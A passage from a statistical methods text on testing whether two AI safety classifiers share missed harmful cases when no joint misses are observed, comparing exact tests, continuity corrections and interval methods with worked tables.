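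Moderate dependence is much harder to rule out. If the true odds ratio were 3, the tester would still see no joint misses about one time in six. For classifiers that miss 2% and 3% of harmful cases, that odds ratio implies a joint miss rate of 0.16%, nearly three times the 0.06% expected if their misses were independent.

A zero is even weaker evidence that A and B miss the same cases less often than independent classifiers would. Two classifiers that can never miss the same case would produce a zero every time, and independent classifiers produce one 54% of the time, so a zero is less than twice as likely from the first pair as from the second. It therefore gives a developer almost no evidence about whether two very different designs cover each other's weaknesses.

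### How many harmful cases a test needs

Independence predicts npq joint misses, so a tester needs m/(pq) harmful cases to expect m of them. The last column of this table shows the number of cases, about 3/(pq), above which independent classifiers would have less than a 5% chance of producing no joint misses.

| Miss rates | Joint misses expected per 1,000 cases | Cases needed to expect 5 | Cases needed for a zero to be unlikely |
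|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10 | 500 | 300 |
| 5% and 5% | 2.5 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 2% and 3% | 0.6 | 8,300 | 5,000 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.1 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.001 | 5 million | 3 million |

Halving both classifiers' miss rates quadruples the number of harmful cases needed to test whether their misses are dependent. Yang could show dependence between the two judges with only 560 harmful actions because each judge missed more than 10% of them. A developer who cuts both miss rates tenfold needs a hundred times as many harmful cases to repeat the analysis. Those cases need to be distinct, since copies add little information.

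The figure of five comes from an old rule of thumb. Breslow and Day say that the usual approximate tests of independence are reasonably good for p-values of about 0.05 or more if the expected count in every cell is at least five. William Cochran gave looser advice in the 1950s, asking for an expected count of at least one in every cell and below five in only a few. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2006) point out in *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* that people who followed his advice would rarely have met an empty cell. This may be why statisticians of the time paid little attention to empty cells.

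Five expected joint misses are enough for the approximations but don't give the test much statistical power. Suppose the tester runs 8,300 cases and the true joint miss rate is twice the product of the classifiers' separate miss rates. The tester would need to see at least ten joint misses to reject independence in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and that would happen only about half the time.

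### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximations. It holds both classifiers' totals fixed and calculates the probability, under independence, of an overlap at least as extreme as the observed one. This calculation gave the 0.54 for no joint misses. It works with empty cells because the totals and the assumption of independence determine every probability it uses, so it doesn't have to estimate the odds ratio.

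With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test needs at least three joint misses to show that A and B miss together more often than chance would predict. The one-sided p-value is 0.46 for one joint miss, 0.12 for two and 0.02 for three. The actual false-alarm rate is only 2%, because no number of joint misses gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.12. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the test's conservatism mainly to such gaps between possible p-values.

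The last column of the table of true odds ratios therefore also gives the power of the test. If the true odds ratio is 3, Fisher's test will detect the dependence 22% of the time. Even if it is 5, the test will detect the dependence slightly less than half the time.

The test has no power to show the opposite, that A and B share fewer misses than independent classifiers would. Even an overlap of zero, the strongest possible evidence for this, has a one-sided p-value of 0.54 with these totals. The test set would have to be about five times as large for an overlap of zero to be significant.

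Unconditional tests, which don't hold both totals fixed, do somewhat better than Fisher's. They are generally more powerful in small and moderate samples, according to Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009) in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*. They also suit classifier comparisons better, since the tester doesn't choose the totals. But if independent classifiers would have no joint misses more than half the time, no sensible test can treat zero joint misses as strong evidence against independence.

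The most serious mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of independence. The two-sided p-value for the running example is 1, the highest possible, but this means only that no other overlap is more likely under independence. Breslow and Day give a table of seven people for which Fisher's test is far from significant in either direction. Even the 80% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.03 to 18, so the data are compatible with a very strong association in either direction.

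### The data needed to show low correlation

To support a claim of independence, a tester has to decide how much dependence would be tolerable and then collect enough data to rule out more than that. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) worked out what this would take for self-driving cars. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* examines whether using two neural networks to detect other road users would reduce the data needed to prove that a car is safe.

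Let t be the highest failure rate allowed for the whole system. Showing directly that the rate is below t with 95% confidence takes about 3/t test cases, even if none is a failure. In the researchers' most favourable scenario, this comes to 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. If the system has two independent networks and fails only when both do, each network may fail at a rate of √t. This rate is much higher than t and so easier to test, and the requirement drops to about 52 million frames.

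The saving shrinks quickly if the failures are correlated. If phi is ρ, both networks fail together at a rate of about ρ√t + t. When √t is tiny, even a phi of 0.01 makes ρ√t much larger than t, and the saving falls from a factor of nearly 29,000 to about 100. To keep the full saving, the developer has to prove that phi is about as small as √t.

If the true value of phi is zero, an estimate from n cases has a standard error of about 1/√n. Keeping the 95% margin of error, 1.96/√n, at or below √t takes at least 3.84/t cases, slightly more than the 3/t needed to test the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving low correlation takes essentially as much data as testing the system directly, so redundancy doesn't avoid the testing problem.

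They also trained pairs of networks on simple image-recognition tasks. Even the most diverse networks had a phi close to 0.60. A correlation that high is easy to detect when errors are common. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but also made the individual networks less accurate.

For A and B, t is the joint miss rate expected under independence, 0.06%, so 3.84/t is 6,400 harmful cases. For two classifiers that each miss 0.1%, it is 3.8 million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the normal approximation is crude for so few joint misses, but they agree well with the earlier table. They are also modest targets, because a phi of √t would still double the joint miss rate. A tester with that many cases could estimate the joint miss rate by counting joint misses, without assuming independence.

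## Continuity corrections

A continuity correction is a small number that analysts add to the cells of a table so that the odds ratio and its standard error come out finite. The most popular one adds 0.5 to all four cells. For A and B, who share no misses and have 20 and 30 misses of their own, the corrected odds ratio is

(0.5 × 950.5)/(20.5 × 30.5) = 0.76

Applying Woolf's formula to the corrected counts gives a standard error of 1.44 for the log odds ratio and a 95% confidence interval of 0.045 to 13 for the odds ratio.

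The estimated odds ratio of 0.76, which mildly suggests that A and B miss different cases, depends heavily on the choice to add 0.5. Adding 0.1 gives 0.16, adding two thirds gives exactly 1, and adding 1 gives 1.46. With the same data, one tester could report that the classifiers tend to miss different cases and another that they tend to miss the same ones.

When a is zero, the corrected odds ratio is roughly the number added to a divided by 0.63, the number of joint misses that the other three cells predict under independence. The analyst chooses the number added to a, so the corrected odds ratio depends on that choice as well as on the test data.

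### Where the 0.5 comes from

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the statistician Francis Anscombe both published the correction in 1956, a year after Woolf's paper. John Gart used it in a confidence interval in 1966, and Agresti suggests that the interval should perhaps carry all three names. Haldane and Anscombe wanted to reduce bias as well as avoid division by zero. Adding 0.5 removes most of the bias in the estimated log odds ratio, provided that the expected counts are not small.

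To see why, take one cell with an observed count X and an expected count m. The logarithm curves downwards, so a count that falls below m lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large excess raises it. The average of log X is therefore below log m, by about the variance of X divided by 2m². In a test with n cases, that variance is m(1 − m/n), so the shortfall is 1/(2m) − 1/(2n). Adding a constant k to the count raises its logarithm by about k/m. Together these give

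average of log(X + k) ≈ log m + (k − ½)/m + 1/(2n)

The log odds ratio adds the logarithms for cells a and d and subtracts those for b and c. The four 1/(2n) terms cancel, and the remaining bias is

(k − ½) × (1/m_a − 1/m_b − 1/m_c + 1/m_d)

where m_a to m_d are the four expected counts. This is zero when k is ½. The derivation doesn't require either classifier's total to be fixed in advance, so it applies to a test of two safety classifiers as well as to a clinical trial.

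The approximation requires the observed counts to stay fairly close to their expected values, which is impossible for a cell with an expected count of 0.6 joint misses. We can check how badly it fails by averaging the log odds ratio over all possible counts. The table gives this average for independent classifiers, whose true odds ratio is 1. We assume that cell a follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for a rare count, and that the other three cells are large enough to add almost no bias. The right-hand column shows the average converted back to an odds ratio.

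| Expected joint misses | Typical odds ratio after adding 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 |

The correction works very well when the expected number of joint misses is about two or more. When it is below one, the correction makes independent classifiers look dependent, and this error grows quickly as the classifiers improve.

Agresti states the result for large samples, a condition that is easily lost when other sources repeat it. MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a guide from a research unit in Cambridge, quotes a later paper for the claim that adding ½ minimises the bias, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention sample size.

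### Firth's penalised likelihood

In 1993 David Firth published a general method for reducing bias in statistical models. Researchers now often use it when logistic regression gives infinite estimates. For a single miss table, it gives the same answer as adding 0.5 to each cell.

Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Firth's method adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, equal to half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. For a miss table, let π₁ be the probability that B misses a case that A missed, and π₂ the probability that B misses a case that A caught. The determinant is then proportional to π₁(1 − π₁)π₂(1 − π₂). Half its logarithm adds ½ to the coefficient of each of the four log probabilities, so the penalised log-likelihood becomes

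(a + ½) log π₁ + (b + ½) log(1 − π₁) + (c + ½) log π₂ + (d + ½) log(1 − π₂)

This is the ordinary log-likelihood of a table with half a case added to every cell. It is largest when the odds are (a + ½)/(b + ½) for the cases A missed and (c + ½)/(d + ½) for the cases A caught. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the Haldane-Anscombe odds ratio.

A tester who switches from adding 0.5 to Firth's method will therefore get the same 0.76 for A and B, but the interval can change. Software often computes the interval for Firth's estimate from the penalised likelihood, using as endpoints the odds ratios at which the likelihood has dropped by a set amount from its maximum. For A and B this interval runs from about 0.006 to 5.8, compared with 0.045 to 13 from Woolf's formula. The two differ because the likelihood is very lopsided when a is zero, while Woolf's formula makes the interval symmetric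 around the log odds ratio.

The derivation also shows that the correction assumes two imaginary cases, spread evenly over the four cells, so that each classifier misses half of them and the two jointly miss a quarter. A Bayesian would treat these cases as a prior belief. They barely change the count of 950 cases that both classifiers caught, but they make up the entire count in cell a.

SAS's manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* tests Firth's method on 1,000 simulated tables of 100 observations each, in which one cell is almost certain to be empty. The simulation code sets the log odds ratio at 16, so the true odds ratio is about 9 million. The average estimate is 232 with Firth's method and 152 with an exact method. The highest upper limit among the 1,000 Firth intervals is about 111,000, so all of them fall below the true value. The exact intervals have no upper limit, so they can't fall below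 it. The manual still concludes, from this and other examples, that Firth's method compares favourably with the alternatives.

If two safety classifiers apply different thresholds to the same score, Firth's method also gives a finite odds ratio when the correct value is infinite.

### Correcting every table or only those with a zero

Many analysts add 0.5 only when a table has an empty cell. This is a different estimator from the one Haldane and Anscombe proposed. Their derivation assumes that the analyst adds 0.5 to every table.

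Walter (1985), in *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression*, compared correcting every table with correcting only when necessary, by checking every possible table for a range of small samples and odds ratios. Correcting every table usually gave less bias and a smaller mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth), so Walter advised against correcting only when necessary. Walter allowed for possible exceptions where the analyst already has good estimates of the two groups' probabilities.

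Weber, Knapp and colleagues (2020), in *Zero‐cell corrections in random‐effects meta‐analyses*, found the opposite for meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. In their simulations, correcting every study's table did worse than correcting only the tables with an empty cell, and they strongly discourage correcting every table. This doesn't contradict Walter's finding, because a meta-analysis usually gives each study a weight based on its standard error. Adding 0.5 to a table therefore changes the study's weight as well as its estimate. Testing a single pair of classifiers involves no such weighting, so Walter's setting is the closer match.

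Even so, Walter's advice to always add 0.5 does worse for A and B if they are independent. With totals of 20 and 30 misses, always adding 0.5 gives odds ratio estimates of 0.76, 2.5, 4.5 and 6.9 for zero, one, two and three joint misses. If the tester adds 0.5 only when there are no joint misses, the last three estimates are 1.7, 3.8 and 6.2. Averaged on the log scale over the overlaps that independent classifiers would produce, the estimate is 1.4 with constant correction and 1.2 with correction only for zeros, while the true odds ratio is 1. If the true odds ratio is 5, the averages are 5.0 and 4.3. Always correcting therefore does better once the tester can expect two or three joint misses, and correcting only zeros does slightly better when zero is the most likely result. In either case, the tester should choose before seeing the table.

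The name "continuity correction" also causes confusion with a method that Frank Yates published in 1934 for the chi-squared test of independence. The test compares the observed count in each cell with the expected count, and it uses a smooth curve to approximate counts that can only be whole numbers. Yates's correction subtracts 0.5 from each difference to allow for this. It doesn't change the table or the odds ratio, so it doesn't help when a cell is empty. For A and B, it raises the p-value from 0.43 to 0.89, although the approximation is poor with an expected count of 0.6. *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, a paper on a type of vaccine study, nonetheless calls adding 0.5 to each cell "Yates' correction".

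### Other constants

Statisticians have proposed adding constants from 0.25 to 1. In *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021) compare several of these constants for the relative risk, the ratio of two groups' probabilities of an event. They simulated 100,000 pairs of equal-sized groups, with 10 or 50 members each, for every combination of probabilities. When events were uncommon, adding 0.5 gave the longest confidence intervals and was the most cautious choice in most settings. Adding 1 gave the shortest intervals, but they contained the true value too rarely for some very large and very small relative risks.

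A larger constant narrows the interval because the formula treats the added cases as real observations. Raising the constant from 0.1 to 1 reduces the standard error of the log odds ratio for A and B from 3.2 to 1.0, although the tester has no new data on the classifiers.

*Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) describes Nicholas Jewell's suggestion to add 1 to cells b and c only. This correction is meant to reduce bias in the odds ratio itself rather than in its logarithm. For independent classifiers with the same totals as A and B, the average estimate is almost exactly 1, the true value. But cell a gets no addition, so the estimate is 0 in the 54% of tests with no joint misses. It is at least 1.6 in the rest, so every individual estimate is misleading.

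### The treatment-arm and empirical corrections

Michael Sweeting, Alexander Sutton and Paul Lambert proposed two corrections in *What to Add to Nothing?* (2004; *Erratum* 2006) to fix a problem with groups of unequal size. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to 900, and nobody in either group has a certain side effect. Adding 0.5 to every cell amounts to counting half a side effect in each group, which makes the odds ratio about 9 even though the trial found no difference between the groups.

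The treatment-arm correction adds a smaller number to the smaller group (an "arm" is one group in a trial). Wei and colleagues add n₁/(n₁ + n₂) to both cells of the first arm and n₂/(n₁ + n₂) to both cells of the second, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the arms. The drug trial would get 0.1 and 0.9, which makes its odds ratio exactly 1. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, describe the correction as based on the reciprocal of the opposite group's size, which is equivalent if the two corrections add up to 1.

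Miss tables are far more unbalanced than most trials. If we treat the cases A missed as one arm and the cases it caught as the other, the arms have 20 and 980 members. Had B missed nothing at all, adding 0.5 would give an odds ratio of 48, and the treatment-arm correction would give 1. This is a real advantage. For the actual example, with 30 misses by B, the correction adds 0.02 to cells a and b and 0.98 to cells c and d:

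(0.02 × 950.98)/(20.02 × 30.98) = 0.031

The choice of arms is arbitrary, however, because neither classifier is a treatment. If the arms are the 30 cases B missed and the 970 it caught, the correction adds 0.03 to cells a and c and 0.97 to cells b and d, and the odds ratio becomes 0.045. Swapping the classifiers therefore raises the corrected odds ratio by almost 50%, although it would not change the ordinary odds ratio.

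For the empirical correction, the analyst first pools the odds ratios of the trials in a meta-analysis that had events in both arms. In each remaining trial, the corrections for the two arms still add up to 1, but the analyst sets their ratio so that a trial with no events in either arm would have roughly the pooled odds ratio. Friedrich and colleagues give an example in which this correction can't be used because none of the trials had events in both arms.

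A single miss table has no other trials to supply an odds ratio, but a tester could take one from another pair of classifiers, such as the 15.2 for Yang's two LLM judges. With A's misses as the arm, this would add 0.24 to cell a and give A and B an odds ratio of 0.36. Using the 0.86 from Yang's rule filter and judge would instead give them an odds ratio of 0.026. The tester would need a good reason to think that A and B resemble one pair and not the other, and the estimate of A and B's dependence would then come mostly from that resemblance.

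### Smoothing towards independence

Agresti objects that adding the same constant to every cell pulls the table towards equal counts, when it is usually more sensible to pull it towards independence. His correction also adds two imaginary cases, but distributes them as the two classifiers' totals would predict if their misses were independent. Each cell gets

2 × (row total × column total)/n²

For A and B, the correction adds 2 × 20 × 30/1,000² = 0.0012 to cell a. It adds 0.039, 0.059 and 1.9 to cells b, c and d, which gives an odds ratio of 0.0019.

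Pulling the table towards independence still leaves the odds ratio far from 1 and close to its uncorrected value of zero, because the two added cases are only 0.2% of this table. Agresti developed the method for groups of roughly 10 to 50, where two extra cases matter more. In any large table with no joint misses and low miss rates, the estimate will be close to 2/n. For example, two classifiers that each miss 2 cases in 1,000 and share none would also get an odds ratio of 0.002, even though independent classifiers with those miss rates would almost never share any.

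Agresti also sets the interval's lower limit to zero if cell a or d is empty, and removes its upper limit if b or c is empty, because the data are compatible with odds ratios that extreme. This fixes a fault in the 0.5 interval for A and B, which excludes every odds ratio below 0.045 even though two classifiers that never fail together would produce this table.

The results for the running example are as follows, with intervals from Woolf's formula except for the lower limit in the last row.

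| Correction | Added to cell a | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to every cell | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.0003 to 79 |
| 0.25 to every cell | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.007 to 20 |
| 0.5 to every cell | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.045 to 13 |
| 1 to every cell | 1 | 1.46 | 0.19 to 11 |
| Treatment-arm, by A's verdicts | 0.02 | 0.031 | below 0.000001 to 32,000 |
| Treatment-arm, by B's verdicts | 0.03 | 0.045 | below 0.000001 to 3,800 |
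| Towards independence | 0.0012 | 0.0019 | 0 to 7 × 10²¹ |

The highest estimate is about 770 times the lowest. All seven intervals include 1, so none of them supports a claim of dependence in either direction, but quoting the estimates without the intervals can mislead readers. The very wide intervals in the last three rows also show that Woolf's formula was not meant for counts as small as 0.02, because the reciprocal of such a small count is much larger than the other terms in the formula.

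### Evidence from pooled trials

Most research on continuity corrections concerns meta-analyses of medical trials, where zero counts are common. Wei and colleagues cite a sample of 500 medical evidence reviews published by Cochrane, in which 30% of the meta-analyses included at least one trial with no events in one arm.

Sweeting and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of rare events and found that adding 0.5 gave badly biased results when the arms were very unequal. Their two alternatives generally did better. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this and another simulation study, and report that adding 0.5 biases the odds ratio under two of the standard methods for pooling trials.

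The choice of correction can also decide whether a result is statistically significant. Friedrich and colleagues reanalysed trials of heparin after hip surgery, in which 8 of 245 patients in one group and none of 292 in the other had a non-fatal blood clot in the lung. A third of these trials had no events in either arm. When they included those trials, the pooled odds ratio stayed significant with a correction of 0.5 but not with the treatment-arm correction.

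*The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* (Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 885 Cochrane meta-analyses with seven methods to measure how much this matters in practice. In about 30% of the meta-analyses, the Mantel-Haenszel method (a way of pooling tables) gave odds ratios with and without a fixed correction that differed by a factor of more than 1.25. Comparing the corrected results with logistic regression gave a similar figure. These differences alone don't show which method is wrong, but together with the simulations they are good evidence that the correction distorted some of the published results.

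The correction was also unnecessary in these cases. According to the documentation of metafor, a meta-analysis package, the Mantel-Haenszel method works with an empty cell in individual trials unless the same cells are empty in all of them. Three other widely used programs, including Cochrane's RevMan, apply a correction anyway, according to the same documentation. Tsujimoto and colleagues note in *Authors' reply* (2025) that RevMan still had no option to turn off the correction for this method.

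Some of these findings apply to a test of two classifiers, including the general lesson that the constant can determine the conclusion when events are rare. The problem with unequal groups certainly applies, because it comes from the arithmetic of a single table, and the groups in a miss table are extremely unequal.

Most of the remedies don't apply here, because with only one table the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is ad/(bc), which is zero again, and ordinary logistic regression gives the same answer. The bias may also run in a different direction. Critics of the correction in medicine complain that it pulls estimates towards 1 and hides real effects. In the table for A and B, raising the constant from 0.1 to 1 moves the estimate from below 1 to above it, and adding 10 to every cell would give an odds ratio of 8. The row and column totals are so unequal that making the cell counts more even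 creates dependence.

### Coverage when joint misses are rare

The best argument for adding 0.5 is that the resulting intervals are usually reliable. Agresti drew 10,000 pairs of event probabilities at random and calculated how often the nominal 95% interval would contain the true odds ratio. For two groups of 20, coverage averaged 95.4%, and it never fell below 94.4% when the true odds ratio was below 10. The intervals were also shorter than those from Woolf's uncorrected formula. Liu also lists better interval coverage as a benefit of adding 0.5, but notes that Fisher's exact test can't use the correction because it needs whole numbers.

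Agresti also proved that coverage must fall to zero when the true odds ratio is extreme enough. For any fixed constant and group sizes, there are only finitely many possible tables, so one of them has the highest upper limit. None of the intervals can contain a true odds ratio above that limit, so coverage there is zero. In the simulations with groups of 10, coverage was good up to an odds ratio of about 11 and very poor for some settings above 55. Smoothing towards independence, with the adjusted limits, gave much better coverage. For groups of 20, its lowest coverage in any setting was 86%, compared with zero for the 0.5 interval.

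Agresti therefore recommends the 0.5 interval only if the odds ratio is likely to be small, say below five, and the group sizes are not very unbalanced. In his simulations with groups of 5 to 50, the interval was dependable for odds ratios below five when neither group was more than twice the size of the other. For A and B, one group is 49 times the size of the other. The simulations also drew event probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so few of them involved rare events.

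We can calculate the coverage directly for classifiers with the same totals as A and B. The intervals after adding 0.5 are:

| Joint misses | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.045 to 13 | 54% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.45 to 14 | 34% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18 | 10% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 2.1 to 23 | 2% |

With two joint misses, the 95% interval for the odds ratio already excludes 1, the true value when the classifiers are independent. Independent classifiers share two or more misses about 12% of the time, so the interval contains the true value only about 88% of the time. If the true odds ratio is just below 0.45, only the interval for zero joint misses contains it, and coverage falls to about 76%.

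The upper end of the interval for zero joint misses is too high. The interval includes 10, although a true odds ratio of 10 would almost never produce zero joint misses with these totals.

The interval from Firth's penalised likelihood avoids some of this. It excludes 1 only when there are at least three joint misses, the same threshold as in Fisher's exact test, so its coverage for independent classifiers with these totals is 98%. A tester who still wants to add 0.5 should at least use this interval instead of Woolf's.

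The correction does the most harm to very good classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each miss a handful of 1,000 harmful cases and have no misses in common. Adding 0.5 to every cell and using Woolf's formula gives:

| Misses by each classifier | Joint misses expected if independent | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.24 to 81 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 16 | 0.80 to 330 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 41 | 1.8 to 940 |
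| 2 | 0.004 | 80 | 3.0 to 2,100 |

With five misses each, the corrected odds ratio is slightly higher than the one for Yang's two judges, who shared about half their misses. With three or fewer misses each, the interval excludes 1, so the tester would report statistically significant evidence that the classifiers fail together, even though they never missed the same case. Intervals from Firth's penalised likelihood still include 1 in all four rows, but the estimates are the same as the corrected ones.

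## Exact intervals and estimates that add nothing to the table

Woolf's formula needs four positive counts, which is why testers add fractions of a case to the table. Exact methods use the table as it is. They start from the probability of the observed number of joint misses under each possible odds ratio, which is as easy to calculate for zero joint misses as for ten. For A and B, exact methods give an upper limit of 5.4 or 6.8 for the odds ratio, depending on the convention. They don't give one agreed estimate, but the two usual ones are 0 and 1.1.

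### The distribution of the overlap

Exact methods treat both classifiers' totals as fixed. Let n_A be the number of cases that A misses and n_B the number that B misses. Once we know these totals and n, the number of joint misses a determines the other three cells:

b = n_A − a, c = n_B − a, d = n − n_A − n_B + a

Under the multinomial distribution, the probability of a table is proportional to p₁ᵃ p₂ᵇ p₃ᶜ p₄ᵈ/(a! b! c! d!). Substituting for b, c and d and dropping every factor that doesn't depend on a leaves

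(p₁p₄/(p₂p₃))ᵃ/(a! b! c! d!)

The ratio in brackets is the true odds ratio ψ, and the factorials are proportional to the number of ways to choose an overlap of that size. This is Breslow and Day's formula again, known as the noncentral hypergeometric distribution. Its only unknown is ψ because the two marginal miss rates have cancelled out, so we can assess dependence without estimating them.

For A and B, the formula gives this chance of seeing no joint misses:

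P(0) = 1/(1 + 0.631ψ + 0.183ψ² + 0.032ψ³ + 0.004ψ⁴ + …)

The chance falls steadily as the odds ratio rises, and the methods below differ in the point they pick on this curve.

Ecologists use the same distribution to study whether two species tend to live in the same places. Mainali and Slud (2025), in *CooccurrenceAffinity*, derive it by placing one species at random sites, then letting the other occupy each site with one probability if the first is present and another if it is absent. They keep only the outcomes in which the second species occupies its observed number of sites. Swapping the species gives the same distribution, so exact methods give the same odds ratio whichever classifier comes first, unlike the treatment-arm correction.

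### Two estimates that disagree

The conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is the odds ratio that makes the observed number of joint misses most probable, given the totals. At this odds ratio, the expected number of joint misses equals the observed number, unless the observed number is the smallest or largest the totals allow. The estimate can differ noticeably from ad/(bc) in small tables. In Liu's example, with cells of 15, 4, 5 and 26, ad/(bc) is 19.5 and the conditional estimate is 17.9. In the running example, the two agree to within 1% for one, two or three joint misses.

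With no joint misses, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate of the odds ratio is 0, because a count of zero is certain at that value. The statistics program R reports this estimate with Fisher's test (R Documentation, *fisher.test*). Bolker (2009) quotes the code in *How odds ratio is computed in fisher.test()?*. It returns 0 without any calculation if the overlap is the smallest possible, and infinity if it is the largest. Mainali and Slud defend such extreme estimates as a sign that the data are inconclusive. Their software prints a large finite number instead of an infinite log odds ratio, but they warn users to treat it as infinite.

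The other estimate is designed to be too high as often as it is too low, a property known as median unbiasedness. Karim Hirji, Anastasios Tsiatis and Cyrus Mehta published the method in 1989, and the manual page for Stata's regression command *exlogistic* gives the steps. The program finds the odds ratio at which an overlap of *a* or more has a probability of ½, and the one at which an overlap of *a* or less has a probability of ½. It then averages the two on the log scale.

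If a is 0, an overlap of 0 or more is certain at every odds ratio, so the first value doesn't exist and the program uses only the second. For A and B, the second value is 1.13, the odds ratio at which P(0) equals ½.

Stata and SAS use the conditional estimate by default and switch to the median-unbiased one only when the log odds ratio would be infinite. Two testers with the same table can therefore get different answers, 0 from R and 1.1 from Stata or SAS, without either making a mistake.

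| Joint misses | Conditional estimate | Median-unbiased estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 to 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.04 to 12 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.40 to 17 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 to 23 |

The estimates nearly agree except in the first row. Mainali and Slud's median interval helps explain why. For a given overlap, it is the range of odds ratios under which that overlap is the median result, and its width measures how much ambiguity comes from counts being whole numbers. For one joint miss, the interval runs from 1.13 to 2.98, and both estimates fall inside it. For zero joint misses, it runs from 0 to 1.13, with the conditional estimate at the bottom and the median-unbiased estimate at the top.

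With these totals, the median-unbiased estimate is never below 1.13, so it is always too high if the classifiers are independent. The 1.1 is therefore not a sign that A and B are close to independent. A median-unbiased estimate should be too high as often as it is too low, but this holds only approximately when the data can take so few values.

The median-unbiased estimate also has the same weakness as adding 0.5 when the classifiers are very good. If two classifiers each miss 5 of 1,000 cases and share none, the estimate is 31, even higher than the 16 from adding 0.5. The exact 95% interval, 0 to about 280, at least shows that the estimate is worthless. SAS's manual warns that the estimate is finite but might not be near the true value.

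### Exact and mid-P limits

The exact interval contains every odds ratio that a test would not reject. For a two-sided 95% interval, we find the upper limit by raising the odds ratio until the probability of an overlap no larger than the observed one falls to 2.5%. We find the lower limit by reducing the odds ratio until the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one falls to 2.5%.

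With no joint misses, nothing rules out small odds ratios, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 6.8, the odds ratio at which P(0) falls to 2.5%. A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% at that end, which lowers the limit to 5.4. If A and B truly miss 2% and 3% of harmful cases, the two upper limits correspond to joint miss rates of 0.32% and 0.27%.

Mainali and Slud recommend one-sided intervals when the overlap is the smallest or largest possible. SAS applies this automatically, so for A and B it would print 5.4 as the upper limit of a 95% interval. Switching to a one-sided limit only after seeing no shared misses weakens the guarantee slightly. If the true odds ratio were just above 5.4, the reported interval would miss it about 6% of the time instead of 5%. It is better to decide before the test that only the upper limit matters. This is usually true for safety,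 because sharing fewer misses than expected is not a problem.

Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary because the overlap can only be a whole number. If A and B are independent, for example, the two-sided 95% interval contains the true odds ratio 98% of the time. The mid-P interval, based on a proposal by H. O. Lancaster, reduces this excess width by counting only half the probability of the observed result. When the observed overlap is zero, the upper limit is the odds ratio at which half of P(0) is 2.5%, so P(0) is 5% and the limit is again 5.4.

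Stata doesn't apply the mid-P rule to the median-unbiased estimate when the log odds ratio is infinite, because under that rule half of P(0) would have to equal ½. P(0) would then have to be 1, and the estimate would go back to 0.

The mid-P interval is narrower, but its coverage can fall below 95%. Mainali and Slud found that its coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of 95% in an example with totals of 50 and 70 out of 150. The totals for A and B are more extreme, and for them the mid-P coverage drops to about 91.5% if the true odds ratio is just above 5.4. The exact two-sided interval has 99% coverage at that odds ratio.

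Mainali and Slud suggest mid-P for exploratory work and Helge Blaker's version of the exact interval where coverage must be guaranteed. Blaker's interval always has at least the stated coverage and is never wider than the ordinary exact interval. Its upper limit for A and B is about 6.2. The two-sided exact test has three versions, so a tester who also reports a p-value should take it from the same method as the interval. The software described in R Documentation's *Exact Conditional Tests for 2 by 2 Tables of Count Data* returns a matching interval for each version.

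### The profile-likelihood interval

The profile-likelihood interval also works without adding anything to the table. For each possible odds ratio, the software finds the marginal miss rates that make the data most probable and records the log-likelihood they give. The 95% interval contains every odds ratio whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution that the method uses as a large-sample approximation.

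For A and B, the likelihood is highest at an odds ratio of 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 3.3. The conditional likelihood gives almost the same limit. This limit is lower than 5.4 or 6.8, but it relies on an approximation that doesn't hold here. A drop of 1.92 in the log-likelihood means the likelihood has fallen to 14.7% of its maximum, so the chance of seeing no joint misses at an odds ratio of 3.3 is still about 15%. If the true odds ratio is slightly higher than 3.3, the "95%" interval will miss it at least that often.

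The chi-squared approximation assumes that the likelihood is roughly bell-shaped around its maximum. With no joint misses, the maximum is at the edge of the possible range, so the likelihood falls on one side only. Firth's penalised interval for the same table ends at 5.8, much closer to the exact limits, but that is because the method adds half a case to every cell.

The results for the running example all come from the same curve:

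| Method | Odds ratio for A and B | Chance of no joint misses at the highest value shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional estimate | 0 | 100% |
| Median-unbiased estimate | 1.1 | 50% |
| Profile-likelihood interval | 0 to 3.3 | 15% |
| Mid-P interval | 0 to 5.4 | 5% |
| Exact interval, one-sided | 0 to 5.4 | 5% |
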